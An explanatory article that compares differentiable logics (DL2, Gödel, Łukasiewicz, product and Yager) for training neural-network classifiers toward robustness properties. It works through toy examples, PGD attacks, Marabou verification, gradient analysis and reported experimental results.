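# Which differentiable logic yields more verified networks? DL2, Gödel, Łukasiewicz, product and Yager compared

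## How a network is trained toward a property and then checked

A differentiable logic translates a written statement about a neural network into a number that training can reduce. The statement might be that small changes to a photograph never change its label, or that a collision-avoidance system never advises "clear of conflict" while another aircraft is dangerously near. Networks trained only on examples often fail to satisfy such statements. In *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021) ran a formal verifier on accurate image classifiers trained this way, and it could confirm robustness to small changes for at most 1.5% of the images. One remedy is to include the statement in the training objective and then run the verifier on the trained network.

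Several differentiable logics can do this. DL2 dates from 2019 and was designed for deep learning. The Gödel, Łukasiewicz, product and Yager logics come from the older field of fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. Two others, STL and QLL, have truth values that can be any real number. All of them are used in the same procedure, which a toy example can show in full.

### A property over a region of inputs

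Suppose a classifier sorts pictures into three classes: shirt, coat and boot. It computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class and labels the picture with the class that has the largest logit. One picture of a shirt, x̂, gets 4.0 for shirt, 3.5 for coat and −1.0 for boot, so the classifier labels it correctly.

A property is a statement that the network must satisfy for every input in a stated region. The usual region is the ε-ball around x̂, meaning all inputs that differ from x̂ by at most ε in every coordinate. To keep the arithmetic visible, let the picture have only two pixels, with values between 0 and 1, and let ε be 0.1. The ball is then a small square. Write a for the change to the first pixel and b for the change to the second, and suppose that on this square the logits are:

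- shirt = 4.0 + 3a + b
- coat = 3.5 − 3a + 2b
- boot = −1.0

### Two robustness properties

Classification robustness holds at x̂ if the true class has the largest logit at every point of the ball. Strong classification robustness holds if the true-class logit is at least a fixed threshold δ at every point of the ball.

The shirt logit is lowest when both pixels drop by 0.1, where it is 3.6. The toy network therefore satisfies strong classification robustness with δ = 3. But if the first pixel drops by 0.1 and the second rises by 0.1, the shirt logit becomes 3.8 and the coat logit 4.0. The label flips to coat, so the network violates classification robustness on the same square.

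The name was accurate for the original version of the property, in which the DL2 paper set a threshold of 0.52 on probabilities. Probabilities sum to one, so a class with more than half of the total must beat every rival. Casadio and colleagues point out that the strong property implies the plain one only if the threshold is above 0.5. In the toy network's bad corner the shirt probability is about 45%, so the original version would have caught the error.

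The threshold moved from probabilities to logits because of verification. Computing probabilities requires the softmax function, which the verifier Marabou did not support for this kind of query, so Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2024; journal version 2025), in *Comparing differentiable logics for learning with logical constraints*, put the threshold on the raw logit. They acknowledge that a network can then meet the property trivially by giving every class a logit above δ. For example, adding 10 to all three toy logits lifts the shirt logit far over the threshold without changing any probability or label. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, kept the logit version and note that it does not prevent label changes. Classification robustness does not imply the logit property either, since logits of 2.0, 0.5 and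 −1.0 across the whole ball would satisfy robustness but miss a threshold of 3.

The two properties also differ in logical form. The strong property is a single comparison between a logit and a number. Classification robustness is a conjunction, requiring the shirt logit to be at least as large as the coat logit and at least as large as the boot logit. This matters when comparing logics, because only classification robustness shows how a logic handles "and". Casadio and colleagues had considered it unusable as a training loss because picking out the largest logit is not differentiable. The 2026 study avoided this problem by writing out the pairwise comparisons and joining them with "and".

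Both properties refer to the true label, and the ball around x̂ includes x̂ itself. A picture that the network misclassifies therefore fails classification robustness even when unperturbed, so the share of pictures with this property cannot exceed the network's accuracy on the same pictures. Casadio and colleagues object to this design because it penalises a network that is stable around a wrong answer, and so mixes accuracy with robustness.

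### Training on violations

Ordinary training lowers a prediction loss, usually cross-entropy, which is small when the network gives the true class a high probability. Training toward a property adds a second term. For one training picture x̂:

total loss = prediction loss at x̂ + λ × (largest logical loss at any x in the ε-ball around x̂)

The logical loss is the number that the differentiable logic assigns to the property at a given input, with larger values for worse violations. The weight λ balances the two terms. Some papers weight both terms, which makes no essential difference.

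One logic may produce much larger loss values or much steeper gradients than another, so a comparison with a single fixed λ could end up measuring the scale of each loss. Flinkow and colleagues used GradNorm, which adjusts the weights during training so that both terms make progress at similar rates. In the 2026 study, λ is calculated from the ratio of the two gradients' sizes, with the same factor of 0.5 for every logic and no separate tuning.

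Nobody can evaluate the logical loss at every point of the ball, so training has two steps. *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues, 2025) describes them as an inner maximisation followed by an adjustment of the weights. The inner maximisation is an attack that searches for the input that violates the property most. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which computes which direction of change in each pixel raises the loss, moves every pixel one step that way, pulls the result back into the ball if it has left, and repeats.

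For the toy network, let the logical loss be the coat logit minus the shirt logit, which is −0.5 at x̂. The loss rises when the first pixel falls and when the second pixel rises. With a step size of 0.04, the first step brings the loss to −0.22 and the second to 0.06, which is already a violation. The third step would overshoot the square, so the projection moves the point back to the corner, where the loss is 0.2.

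The outer step treats that corner as a training example. The prediction loss at x̂ is about 0.48 and the logical loss is 0.2, so with λ at 0.5 the total is 0.58. Gradient descent then changes the network's weights to reduce the total. If the change raised the shirt logit by 0.15 everywhere and lowered the coat logit by the same amount, the shirt logit at the bad corner would be 3.95 and the coat logit 3.85, and classification robustness would hold on the entire square. A real update is based on a whole batch of pictures and makes a much smaller change, and the attack then starts again on the changed network.

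PGD can miss violations because, with a poor step size, it may jump over them or stall. Flinkow and colleagues therefore used Auto-PGD, a 2020 refinement by Croce and Hein that adapts the step size to the loss surface during the search, leaving only the number of iterations to choose. They ran 20 to 40 iterations with 3 to 70 random restarts in training, and doubled the iterations for testing. The search also depends on the loss. If the toy loss were zero wherever the property holds, there would be no slope to follow at x̂, and the search would stay there.

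### Three measures of success

Casadio and colleagues separated three measures that earlier work had tended to blur. Later comparisons adopted their definitions and apply them to test images.

Constraint accuracy is the share of random samples from the ball that satisfy the property. In the toy square, one twelfth of the area violates classification robustness, so x̂ would score about 92%. Random sampling makes a network look even better in high dimensions, where violations can occupy a tiny fraction of the region. Casadio and colleagues found values of 100% and over 98% for two of their properties and did not discuss the measure further.

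Constraint security is the share of test inputs for which an attack finds no violation. The DL2 researchers called this quantity "constraint accuracy." PGD succeeds against x̂, so x̂ counts as insecure. The score depends on both the network and the attack. Because the attack tries to increase the logical loss, the score can also depend on the logic. The 2026 study therefore attacked its networks both with the loss of the logic used in training and with the loss from QLL, the logic it introduced.

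Verified satisfaction is the share of test inputs for which a verifier proves that the property holds at every point in the ball, including points that no sample or attack reached.

On the same inputs, constraint security can never be lower than verified satisfaction. An attack may return only points inside the ball, so if the property is proved for the whole ball, it holds at whichever point the attack returns, and the input counts as secure. An input can also count as secure when the property is false somewhere in the ball, if the attack misses the violation. Rounding leaves a small gap in this argument because verifiers usually reason about exact real numbers while networks run in finite precision, so the two can give different results for a case almost exactly on the boundary. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) had to write special rules for such cases in *The 7th International Verification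 of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

### Proved, refuted or unknown

The two logic comparisons that report proofs both run Marabou through Vehicle, a specification language from Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024). An engineer writes a property once in Vehicle, and a compiler translates it into a training loss, queries for Marabou, and code for the proof assistant Agda. The 2025 comparison used Vehicle only for verification and computed its losses with separate code.

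Each query describes a violation of the property, and Marabou searches for a point that satisfies it. Classification robustness at x̂ needs two queries, one for a point in the square where coat scores higher than shirt and one for a point in the square where boot does. A solution to either query is a counterexample that refutes the property. If Marabou shows that neither query has a solution, it has proved the property. Here the corner that PGD found is a solution to the first query.

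The toy logits are linear, so checking the corners would be enough. A real network is not linear overall, because its ReLU units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. But once we fix which side of zero each unit's input is on, the network is linear again. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Marabou tool uses this. The tool first computes bounds on each unit's input, which determine the side for many units at once. It then splits the remaining units into cases and searches each case for a solution, tightening the bounds as it goes. For piecewise-linear networks like these, the procedure is sound and complete, so with unlimited time it would always reach a correct yes or no.

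Verification can take a long time. Thirty unsettled units allow about a billion combinations, and although good bounds eliminate most of them, the problem is NP-complete, so the running time of every known method grows steeply in the worst case. Both comparisons limited Marabou to 30 seconds per image. An image is labelled "unknown" if Marabou neither proved nor refuted the property for it in that time. A longer limit or a faster verifier could produce either result.

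The treatment of unknowns changes the score. Suppose a verifier proves the property for 40 of 100 images, refutes it for 20 and times out on 40. Verified satisfaction is 40% if all the images are counted, but 67% if only those with an answer are. Flinkow and colleagues left timed-out images out of their 2025 percentages, whereas the 2026 study counts them in the total and lists them in a separate column. When timeouts are left out, verified satisfaction can exceed constraint security, because the two no longer describe the same inputs. The proved share alone also can't show why one logic yields more proofs than another. Its networks may satisfy the property more often, or they may be easier for the verifier to settle in 30 seconds.

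The networks in these studies are small because of these limits. Casadio and colleagues cut their hidden layer from 100 units to 30 before running Marabou. The 2025 comparison used two convolutional layers with 4 and 8 filters, followed by two small layers. Checking three such networks at five values of ε, on 500 images each, took almost 19 hours. In the 2026 study, verification took almost nine days, more than twice as long as training.

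Such comparisons use small networks more for practical reasons than because of a fixed limit in the field. According to Ladner and colleagues, the 2026 verification competition posed problems on networks ranging from about 100 parameters to 138 million, though the largest network had only 18 problems, with an average time limit of 20 minutes each. A comparison of logics needs thousands of checks, repeated for every logic, property and random restart of training. Flinkow and colleagues chose Marabou in 2026 because it accepts a wider class of properties than some of its rivals, but it was not among the 13 tools entered in that year's competition.

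Every stage of this procedure can change the share of inputs proved, including the attack, the weighting, the form of the property and the time limit. The question is whether that share changes when only the logic that turns the property into a loss is changed, and everything else, including the data and the network design, is held fixed.

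## The logics, and what was expected of them by 2022

Switching logics in this procedure changes a few formulas. One turns a comparison such as "coat ≤ shirt" into a number, and the others combine such numbers under "and", "or", "not" and "if … then". By 2022 researchers had worked out how the gradients of most of these formulas behave and had tried many of them in small experiments. Nobody had yet used a verifier to compare the logics, so expectations were based on algebra and on results from tasks quite unlike robustness.

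### DL2: adding up violations

Fischer, Balunović and colleagues (2019), in *DL2*, built their logic around the size of a violation. A value of 0 means that the statement holds, and there is no upper limit to how badly it can fail. The rules are:

- x ≤ y: max(x − y, 0)
- x ≠ y: a positive constant if x equals y, otherwise 0
- A and B: loss of A + loss of B
- A or B: loss of A × loss of B

DL2 rewrites "x < y" as "x ≤ y and x ≠ y", and "x = y" as "x ≤ y and y ≤ x". A sum of non-negative numbers is zero only if every term is zero, and a product is zero if any factor is. So the loss is 0 exactly when the statement is true, which is the main theorem of the DL2 paper. In the toy classifier's bad corner, shirt scores 3.8, coat 4.0 and boot −1.0. There, "coat ≤ shirt" has a loss of 0.2 and "boot ≤ shirt" has a loss of 0, so classification robustness has a loss of 0.2.

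DL2 has no formula for "not" because its losses have no upper bound to subtract from, whereas a fuzzy logic can subtract a truth value from 1. DL2 instead rewrites the statement before computing the loss. It moves each "not" inward, swapping "and" with "or", until the "not" reaches a comparison and "not (x ≤ y)" can become "y < x". It treats "if A then B" as "(not A) or B".

Fischer and colleagues needed negation to find counterexamples, because their attack minimises the loss of the negated property. For the toy network at x̂, the negated property, "shirt < coat or shirt < boot", has a loss of 0.5 × 5.0 = 2.5. This loss falls as the coat logit rises, so the attack has a gradient to follow. Flinkow and colleagues instead maximise the loss of the property itself. Under DL2 that loss is flat at x̂, so the attack succeeds only if a random restart lands where the loss is already positive.

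The DL2 paper reported large gains in constraint security over a baseline trained on data alone. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, constraint security for the threshold property rose from 0% to 99.91%, while prediction accuracy stayed at about 93%. For a Lipschitz property, which limits how fast the logits may change between inputs, constraint security rose from 0% to 98.64%, but prediction accuracy fell from 92.79% to 81.10%. These experiments did not include a second logic, so they are stronger evidence for training on properties in general than for DL2's particular formulas.

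### Fuzzy logics and the comparison they lacked

In a fuzzy logic, truth values run from 0 (false) to 1 (true), and the logical loss is 1 minus the truth value. All four fuzzy logics here use 1 − x for "not x". The function for "and" is called a t-norm. Its result does not depend on the order or grouping of its inputs, raising an input never lowers the result, and "true and x" always equals x. The function for "or" follows from those for "and" and "not", since "x or y" means "not (not x and not y)".

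| Logic | x and y | x or y | if x then y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | min(x, y) | max(x, y) | 1 if x ≤ y, otherwise y; or max(1 − x, y), the Kleene–Dienes form |
| Łukasiewicz | max(0, x + y − 1) | min(1, x + y) | min(1, 1 − x + y) |
| Product | xy | x + y − xy | 1 − x + xy, the Reichenbach form; or 1 if x ≤ y, otherwise y/x, the Goguen form |
| Yager, p ≥ 1 | max(0, 1 − ((1 − x)^p + (1 − y)^p)^(1/p)) | min(1, (x^p + y^p)^(1/p)) | y^x, or 1 if both are 0 |

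Gödel and product logic each have two implications because there are two standard ways to define implication. An S-implication computes "not x, or y", which gives the Kleene–Dienes and Reichenbach forms. An R-implication is fully true whenever the conclusion is at least as true as the premise, which gives the Gödel and Goguen forms. For Łukasiewicz logic, both definitions give the same formula. The Yager entry, y^x, is the one whose derivatives Flinkow and colleagues analyse, and it comes from neither definition.

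These formulas start from truth values, but a property of a neural network starts from numbers, and fuzzy logics usually have no rule for turning "4.0 ≤ 3.8" into a truth value. Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2023), in *Logic of Differentiable Logics*, added one. Flinkow and colleagues extended it to all real numbers:

truth of "x ≤ y" = 1 − max(x − y, 0) / (|x| + |y|)

This rule measures violations relative to the size of the numbers. "21 ≤ 20" and "21,000 ≤ 20,000" both score about 0.98, whereas DL2 gives them losses of 1 and 1,000. In the toy network's bad corner, "coat ≤ shirt" is false but still scores 1 − 0.2/7.8, or about 0.974.

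The rule is flat wherever the comparison holds, just as DL2's is. Unlike DL2's, it is also flat when x is positive and y is negative, because the fraction then equals exactly 1 and the truth value is 0, however far apart the numbers are. For example, "3 ≤ −1" and "3 ≤ −0.5" both score 0, so gradient descent gets no signal to raise a negative logit toward a threshold of 3. Probabilities avoid this problem because they are never negative.

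### One conjunction in five logics

Suppose statement A has truth value 0.9 and statement B has 0.2. DL2 uses losses instead of truth values, so the table below subtracts each truth value from 1 to get DL2's losses, here 0.1 and 0.8. The gradients show how fast the combined statement improves as A or B improves. The last two columns repeat the calculation with truth values of 0.3 and 0.4.

| Logic | 0.9 and 0.2 | Gradients | 0.3 and 0.4 | Gradients |
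|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | 0.2 | 0 and 1 | 0.3 | 1 and 0 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0.1 | 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Product | 0.18 | 0.2 and 0.9 | 0.12 | 0.4 and 0.3 |
| Yager, p = 2 | 0.19 | 0.12 and 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.76 and 0.65 |
| DL2 (loss) | 0.9 | 1 and 1 | 1.3 | 1 and 1 |

In Gödel logic, the whole gradient of a conjunction goes to the part with the lower value. In product logic, the gradient for each part equals the value of the other part, so both gradients are small when both values are low, which is when the conjunction most needs correcting. In Łukasiewicz logic, both parts get a gradient of 1 if their values add up to more than 1, and otherwise neither gets any.

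For Yager logic, let S be (1 − x)^p + (1 − y)^p. The conjunction's gradient with respect to x is (1 − x)^(p−1) × S^(1/p − 1) when S is below 1, and zero when S is above 1. With p = 2, for example, truth values of 0.2 and 0.3 give S = 1.13, so the conjunction and its gradient are both zero. When S is below 1 and p is above 1, the weaker conjunct has the larger gradient, but the other's is usually not zero.

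Increasing the parameter p moves Yager logic from Łukasiewicz logic toward Gödel logic. At p = 1 the formula becomes 1 − (1 − x) − (1 − y), which is x + y − 1, the Łukasiewicz "and". As p grows, the larger of 1 − x and 1 − y dominates the sum, and the result approaches the smaller truth value, as in Gödel logic. For truth values of 0.3 and 0.4, the conjunction is 0 at p = 1, 0.08 at p = 2, 0.24 at p = 5 and 0.298 at p = 20, compared with 0.3 in Gödel logic.

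DL2 and Łukasiewicz logic are also more similar than they look. The Łukasiewicz loss is 1 − max(0, x + y − 1), which equals the sum of the two values' shortfalls from 1, capped at 1. On this scale, DL2's loss is the same sum without the cap. The Łukasiewicz gradient is zero once the sum reaches the cap, which Fischer and colleagues used as an argument for DL2. Their example has two values that should both reach 1 and start at 0.2. In Probabilistic Soft Logic, an earlier system that uses the Łukasiewicz "and", the gradient at that point is zero and the search cannot move, while the DL2 loss has a slope of −1 in each value.

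Longer conjunctions make the cap more serious. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen, 2020), the most detailed study of these gradients, proves that a Łukasiewicz conjunction of n parts has a gradient for only 1/n! of the possible truth values. That share is one half for two parts and one in 362,880 for nine. Classification robustness with ten classes needs nine comparisons. Yager logic with p = 2 has a gradient for 79% of the possible values with two parts and for less than 1% with nine.

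These shares assume that every combination of truth values is equally likely, but for a robustness property that is far from true. A comparison that holds scores exactly 1, and "true and x" equals x in every fuzzy logic. So if only one wrong class scores above the true class, all four fuzzy logics give the same truth value (0.974 in the toy network's bad corner) and the same gradient for the failed comparison. Under this comparison rule, they can differ on classification robustness only where two or more wrong classes score above the true class. They cannot differ on strong classification robustness, which is a single comparison.

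DL2 handles "or" by multiplying the losses of the two alternatives, so the gradient for each equals the loss of the other, and the alternative closer to being true gets the larger gradient. Gödel logic gives a gradient only to the truer alternative. In product logic, the gradient for each alternative is 1 minus the value of the other. Łukasiewicz logic pushes both equally until their values x and y add up to 1 and then stops, while Yager logic stops once x^p + y^p reaches 1. These differences matter little for robustness but more for controller properties, some of which contain "or".

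### Shadow-lifting

Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020), in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, approached the same problem from control engineering. They studied how a system can learn tasks stated in signal temporal logic (STL), a language for requirements that unfold over time. STL can provide a score for how well a system performed a task, which a learning algorithm can use as its reward. Varnai and Dimarogonas wanted this score to reflect partial progress, so the value of a conjunction must improve if any one of its parts improves. They called this property shadow-lifting. Formally, the derivative of the conjunction with respect to each part must be positive. Flinkow and colleagues require this where the parts have equal, non-zero values.

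The Gödel "and" fails, since "0.1 and 0.9" scores no higher than "0.1 and 0.2". Łukasiewicz and Yager logic fail because they have flat regions. Product logic passes, and so does DL2, where improvement means a lower loss. Fischer and colleagues had already met this problem in practice when searching for inputs that meet a set of conditions. A limit on the largest change to any pixel gives a gradient only for the pixel that has changed most. When they replaced that limit with a conjunction of one limit per pixel, the search became much faster.

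Varnai and Dimarogonas argued that no conjunction can be shadow-lifting, idempotent and associative at once. Idempotent means that "A and A" has the same value as A, and associative means that the grouping of the parts makes no difference. Any two of the three are possible. DL2's addition is associative and shadow-lifting, but it counts a repeated requirement twice. Gödel's minimum is idempotent and associative, but not shadow-lifting. An ordinary average is idempotent and shadow-lifting, but averaging 0, 0 and 1 in pairs gives 0.5 or 0.25, depending on the grouping. The STL conjunction that Varnai and Dimarogonas designed is not associative either.

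A short argument shows the conflict for a two-part conjunction that is differentiable where its parts are equal:

1. Fix one part at a value r, and let g(b) be the value of "r and b". Associativity and idempotence make "r and (r and b)" equal to "r and b", so g(g(b)) = g(b).
2. Idempotence also gives g(r) = r. If s is the slope of g at r, differentiating both sides there gives s² = s, so s is 0 or 1. The same reasoning applies to the other part.
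3. Shadow-lifting rules out 0, so both slopes are 1. Raising both parts by a tiny amount would then raise the whole by twice that amount.
4. Idempotence allows the whole to rise only by the amount itself, which is a contradiction.

Papers sometimes omit the condition of idempotence. Flinkow and colleagues state that no conjunction can be both associative and shadow-lifting, but addition and multiplication are counterexamples, and the paper's own table marks both as shadow-lifting. Ślusarz and colleagues state all three conditions but report that the original proof fails in their framework, which covers conjunctions of any fixed number of parts. They treat the general claim as a conjecture. The argument above does not settle it, because that argument assumes a differentiable conjunction of two parts.

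### What small experiments suggested

Van Krieken and colleagues tested fuzzy logics on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with labels for only 1% of the training images. The network learned from the remaining images through formulas such as "if x is a zero and y is a zero, then x and y show the same digit". They measured the network's accuracy on the test set, which was about 95.2% when it trained on the labels alone.

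When a single logic supplied all the operators, product logic with the Reichenbach implication did best, at 96.5%, followed by Yager logic with p = 20 at 95.6%, Gödel at 95.3%, Łukasiewicz at 94.9% and Yager logic with p = 2 at 77.7%. In a second task, about pairs of digits that add up to nine, product logic again did best, at 96.1%. Łukasiewicz logic and Yager logic with p = 2 had no gradient throughout that run, so their results were the same as from training on the labels alone.

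The setup favoured product logic in two ways, so its win is less clear than it looks. Its logical loss had ten times the weight of the others. Product logic also used the logarithm of the product when combining a formula's value over many images. The logarithm turns the product into a sum and gives each value x a gradient of 1/x, so the values furthest from true get the largest gradients. For 0.3 and 0.4, the gradients are 3.3 and 2.5, instead of 0.4 and 0.3. Van Krieken and colleagues attribute much of product logic's success to this change, and found that other logics also improved with it. Flinkow and colleagues use 1 minus the product as their loss, without a logarithm, so product logic does not have this advantage in their comparison.

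The ranking reversed in a further experiment, where every configuration used the logarithm across images and the same implication, and only "and" and "or" changed. On the task about sums of nine, Łukasiewicz logic reached 97.0% and Yager logic with p = 2 reached 96.8%, while Gödel and product logic fell to about 20%. The Łukasiewicz and Yager operators now had far fewer values to combine, so their gradients vanished less often. Van Krieken and colleagues recommended combining the logarithm of the product for "for every", a tuned Yager operator for "and" and "or", and an S-implication. The later comparisons tested whole logics, not mixtures of this kind.

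Even with Gödel logic, whose gradients almost never vanish, gradient ascent can get stuck. In "(a or b) and (not a or c)", with a = 0.4, b = 0.2 and c = 0.1, "a or b" has the lower truth value, so gradient ascent raises a. Once a passes 0.5, "not a or c" has the lower truth value, and the gradient pushes a back down. Setting a and c to 1 would make the formula fully true, but c never receives a gradient. From random starting values, gradient ascent found a best solution in 88.8% of cases.

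### The trouble with "if … then"

If a network classifies an object as a raven but not as black, it violates "all ravens are black". Training can correct this by making the conclusion truer, so that the object counts as black, or by making the premise less true, so that it no longer counts as a raven. These corrections correspond to the inferences modus ponens and modus tollens. The table gives the two pushes for a premise x and a conclusion y, with the digit accuracy that van Krieken and colleagues measured when they changed only the implication.

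| Implication | Push up on y | Push down on x | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reichenbach | x | 1 − y | 96.3% |
| Łukasiewicz | 1 if x > y, otherwise 0 | 1 if x > y, otherwise 0 | 96.0% |
| Kleene–Dienes | 1 if x + y > 1, otherwise 0 | 1 if x + y < 1, otherwise 0 | 95.7% |
| Goguen | 1/x if x > y, otherwise 0 | y/x² if x > y, otherwise 0 | 93.6% |
| Gödel | 1 if x > y, otherwise 0 | always 0 | 90.5% |
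| Yager, as y^x | x × y^(x−1) | y^x × ln(1/y) | not tested |

The Reichenbach form follows both kinds of inference. It pushes the conclusion up harder when the premise is more certain, and pushes the premise down harder when the conclusion is less plausible. The Goguen form does nearly the opposite. If "raven" has truth value 0.1 and "black" has 0, the gradient pushing "black" up is 10, even though the network rates the object as unlikely to be a raven. The Gödel form, which never lowers the premise, performed worst.

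Van Krieken and colleagues use a frequency argument to explain why lowering the premise matters. Most objects are neither ravens nor black, so when a network classifies something as a raven that is not black, "raven" is the most likely mistake. This reasoning suits tasks where the formulas stand in for missing labels, but it suits safety requirements less well, because a network can then satisfy "if A then B" by making A false without learning B. The Reichenbach form allows this, which is called vacuous satisfaction. Training that starts from 0.6 for "raven" and 0.5 for "black" could end at 0.3 and 1.

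Flinkow and colleagues analyse DL2's implication as y(1 − x) and conclude that it can never make the premise less true. But 1 − x is a fuzzy negation, which DL2 does not have. With probabilities of 0.6 for shirt, 0.1 for coat and 0.3 for boot, the constraint "if the shirt probability is at least 0.5, then the coat probability is at least the boot probability" has a loss of 0.02 under DL2's own rules. This is the product of the losses for "shirt < 0.5" (0.1) and "boot ≤ coat" (0.2). DL2 therefore allows the loss to be reduced either by closing the gap between boot and coat or by lowering the shirt probability, which is the vacuous repair.

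### Consistency and soundness

Logicians would judge the formulas by how well they preserve truth, and two later papers scored the logics this way. Flinkow and colleagues used a measure of consistency that Grespan and colleagues had proposed. It takes a tautology, a formula that is always true in ordinary logic, and averages its fuzzy truth value over all possible inputs. "P or not P" should average 1. Łukasiewicz logic achieves this, while product logic averages 0.83 and Gödel logic 0.75. Over 22 tautologies, the averages were:

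- Łukasiewicz: 0.93
- Product with a steepened Reichenbach implication: 0.92
- Product with Goguen: 0.87
- Product with Reichenbach: 0.79
- Gödel with Kleene–Dienes: 0.75
- Yager: 0.75
- Gödel with its own R-implication: 0.60

DL2 has no score, because it lacks a general negation and its smallest statements are comparisons, not free truth values. Changing the implication while keeping "and" and "or" the same moves the scores considerably, by 0.15 for Gödel logic and by 0.08 between the two standard forms of product logic. We can therefore infer little about classification robustness from a high score, because that property contains only "and". Flinkow and colleagues treat the measure as an indicator that depends on the tautologies chosen.

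Soundness asks whether a perfect score can be trusted. Ślusarz and colleagues call a logic sound if every formula that receives the top truth value has a proof in a standard proof system. They put their results in a table with several other properties:

| Property | DL2 | Gödel | Łukasiewicz | Yager | Product | STL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly smooth | connectives only | no | no | no | connectives only | yes |
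| Shadow-lifting | yes | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Scale-invariant | yes | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Idempotent | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Associative | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| "And" commutes with "for every" | no | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Sound | yes | yes | no | no | yes | no |

A conjunction is weakly smooth if it is continuous and its gradient is also continuous, except where two parts tie for the lowest value. A scale-invariant conjunction doubles when all its parts double. "And" commutes with "for every" if the worst case of the whole conjunction equals the conjunction of the parts' individual worst cases. Only the minimum guarantees this.

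The result for DL2 covers only formulas without "not" or "if … then". STL fails because its top value is infinity, which no actual comparison reaches. Ślusarz and colleagues attribute Łukasiewicz logic's failure to its implication, which is fully true whenever the conclusion scores at least as high as the premise. Their comparison rule gives "5 ≤ 3" a truth value of 0.75, so "not (5 ≤ 3)" gets 0.25. "If not (5 ≤ 3), then 5 ≤ 3" then scores 1, although its premise is true and its conclusion false. The same formula scores 1 under Gödel's R-implication and the Goguen implication. Gödel and product logic get a "yes" in the table because Ślusarz and colleagues paired them with the Kleene–Dienes and Reichenbach implications.

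An appendix to their paper calls Łukasiewicz logic sound if the language leaves out either negation or implication. Leaving one out is not enough, because "or" causes the same problem. In "5 ≤ 3 or 5 ≤ 3", each half scores 0.75, so the whole scores min(1, 0.75 + 0.75) = 1. Yager logic with p = 2 also gives 1. A network trained on such a property would have zero loss and no gradient while violating both alternatives. Plain conjunctions are safe in every fuzzy logic, because a t-norm never exceeds its smallest part and so reaches 1 only if all the parts do.

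The opposite error affects all the fuzzy logics. "Not (5 ≤ 3)" is true but scores only 0.25, so a network that satisfies it still incurs a loss of 0.75. DL2 gives the same statement a loss of 0.

### The rankings these criteria predict

Each criterion implies an order in which the logics should perform, and the orders conflict:

| Criterion | Predicted order, best first |
|---|---|
| Usable gradient for every part of an "and" | DL2; product; Gödel; Yager; Łukasiewicz |
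| Shadow-lifting | DL2 and product; then Gödel, Łukasiewicz and Yager |
| Digit accuracy, whole logic | Product; Gödel; Łukasiewicz; Yager (p = 2) |
| Digit accuracy, only "and" and "or" changed | Łukasiewicz; Yager (p = 2); Gödel; product |
| Consistency, best implication for each | Łukasiewicz; product; Gödel and Yager |
| Soundness | DL2, Gödel and product; then Łukasiewicz and Yager |

Łukasiewicz logic ranks first on consistency and last on gradients. Product logic ranks first in one set of digit experiments and last in the other. Yager logic's rank depends on its parameter p. It ranks last in the whole-logic experiment but would rank second with p = 20. DL2 ranks first on every criterion that includes it, but half of the criteria don't.

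The criteria also concern different parts of a property. Consistency depends heavily on the implication, and soundness fails because of "or" and "if … then", but classification robustness uses neither connective. Only the criteria about the gradients of "and" are relevant to it, and DL2 does best on those, followed by product logic. By the same criteria, the four fuzzy logics should behave alike wherever only one wrong class scores higher than the true one.

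## 2023 to 2025: comparisons scored by attacks

In 2023, two groups trained the same image classifiers under DL2 and several fuzzy logics. Neither ran a verifier or searched for the worst input in a region. A larger 2025 study added that search and scored most of its networks by constraint security.

### Two preliminary trials

Ślusarz and colleagues built the logics into Vehicle, compiled a robustness property into a loss function and trained a two-layer network on MNIST. The property limits how far the network's outputs may move when the image changes by at most ε. They varied the weight of the logical loss relative to the prediction loss and measured how accuracy and satisfaction of the property changed. They reported the results only as a graph and described them as broadly consistent with earlier work.

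They called these tests preliminary and left a thorough comparison to later research. The loss used random samples from the region because methods for finding the worst input were outside the paper's scope. Random sampling weakens the training signal. In the toy classifier's square, a random point has an 11 in 12 chance of missing the violation, in which case the logical loss is zero.

Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2023), in *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems*, ran a broader trial on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles) and GTSRB (German traffic signs). To leave room for the logics to help, they trained on 10%, 50% and 90% of these datasets respectively and gave 10% of the images wrong labels. They applied the constraints only to the training images, not to a ball around each one.

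For the first two datasets, the constraint described similarity between classes. For example, if the dog probability is at least 0.1, the cat probability must be at least as high as the truck probability. All the fuzzy logics used the product "and" here, so only their implications differed. For traffic signs, the total probability of each group of related signs had to be very low or very high. All the fuzzy logics used the product "or" here, so only their "and" differed. The table gives two percentages, first prediction accuracy and then the share of images that satisfied the constraint.

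| Logic | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 77.55 / 84.31 | 79.06 / 48.65 | 89.93 / 49.97 |
| DL2 | 77.88 / 89.15 | 78.55 / 52.21 | 88.16 / 77.25 |
| Gödel | 63.46 / 91.30 | 77.65 / 81.56 | 88.38 / 74.20 |
| Gödel, Kleene–Dienes | 75.39 / 80.59 | 78.82 / 72.94 | – |
| Łukasiewicz | 64.64 / 97.28 | 76.06 / 87.75 | 85.26 / 78.43 |
| Product, Reichenbach | 76.79 / 92.56 | 79.14 / 80.51 | 86.52 / 77.56 |
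| Product, steepened Reichenbach | 77.06 / 93.63 | 78.30 / 80.87 | – |
| Product, squared Reichenbach | 76.88 / 95.94 | 78.31 / 90.74 | – |
| Product, Goguen | 67.25 / 95.54 | 74.83 / 88.67 | – |
| Yager | 74.14 / 80.15 | 77.81 / 73.19 | 87.47 / 76.47 |

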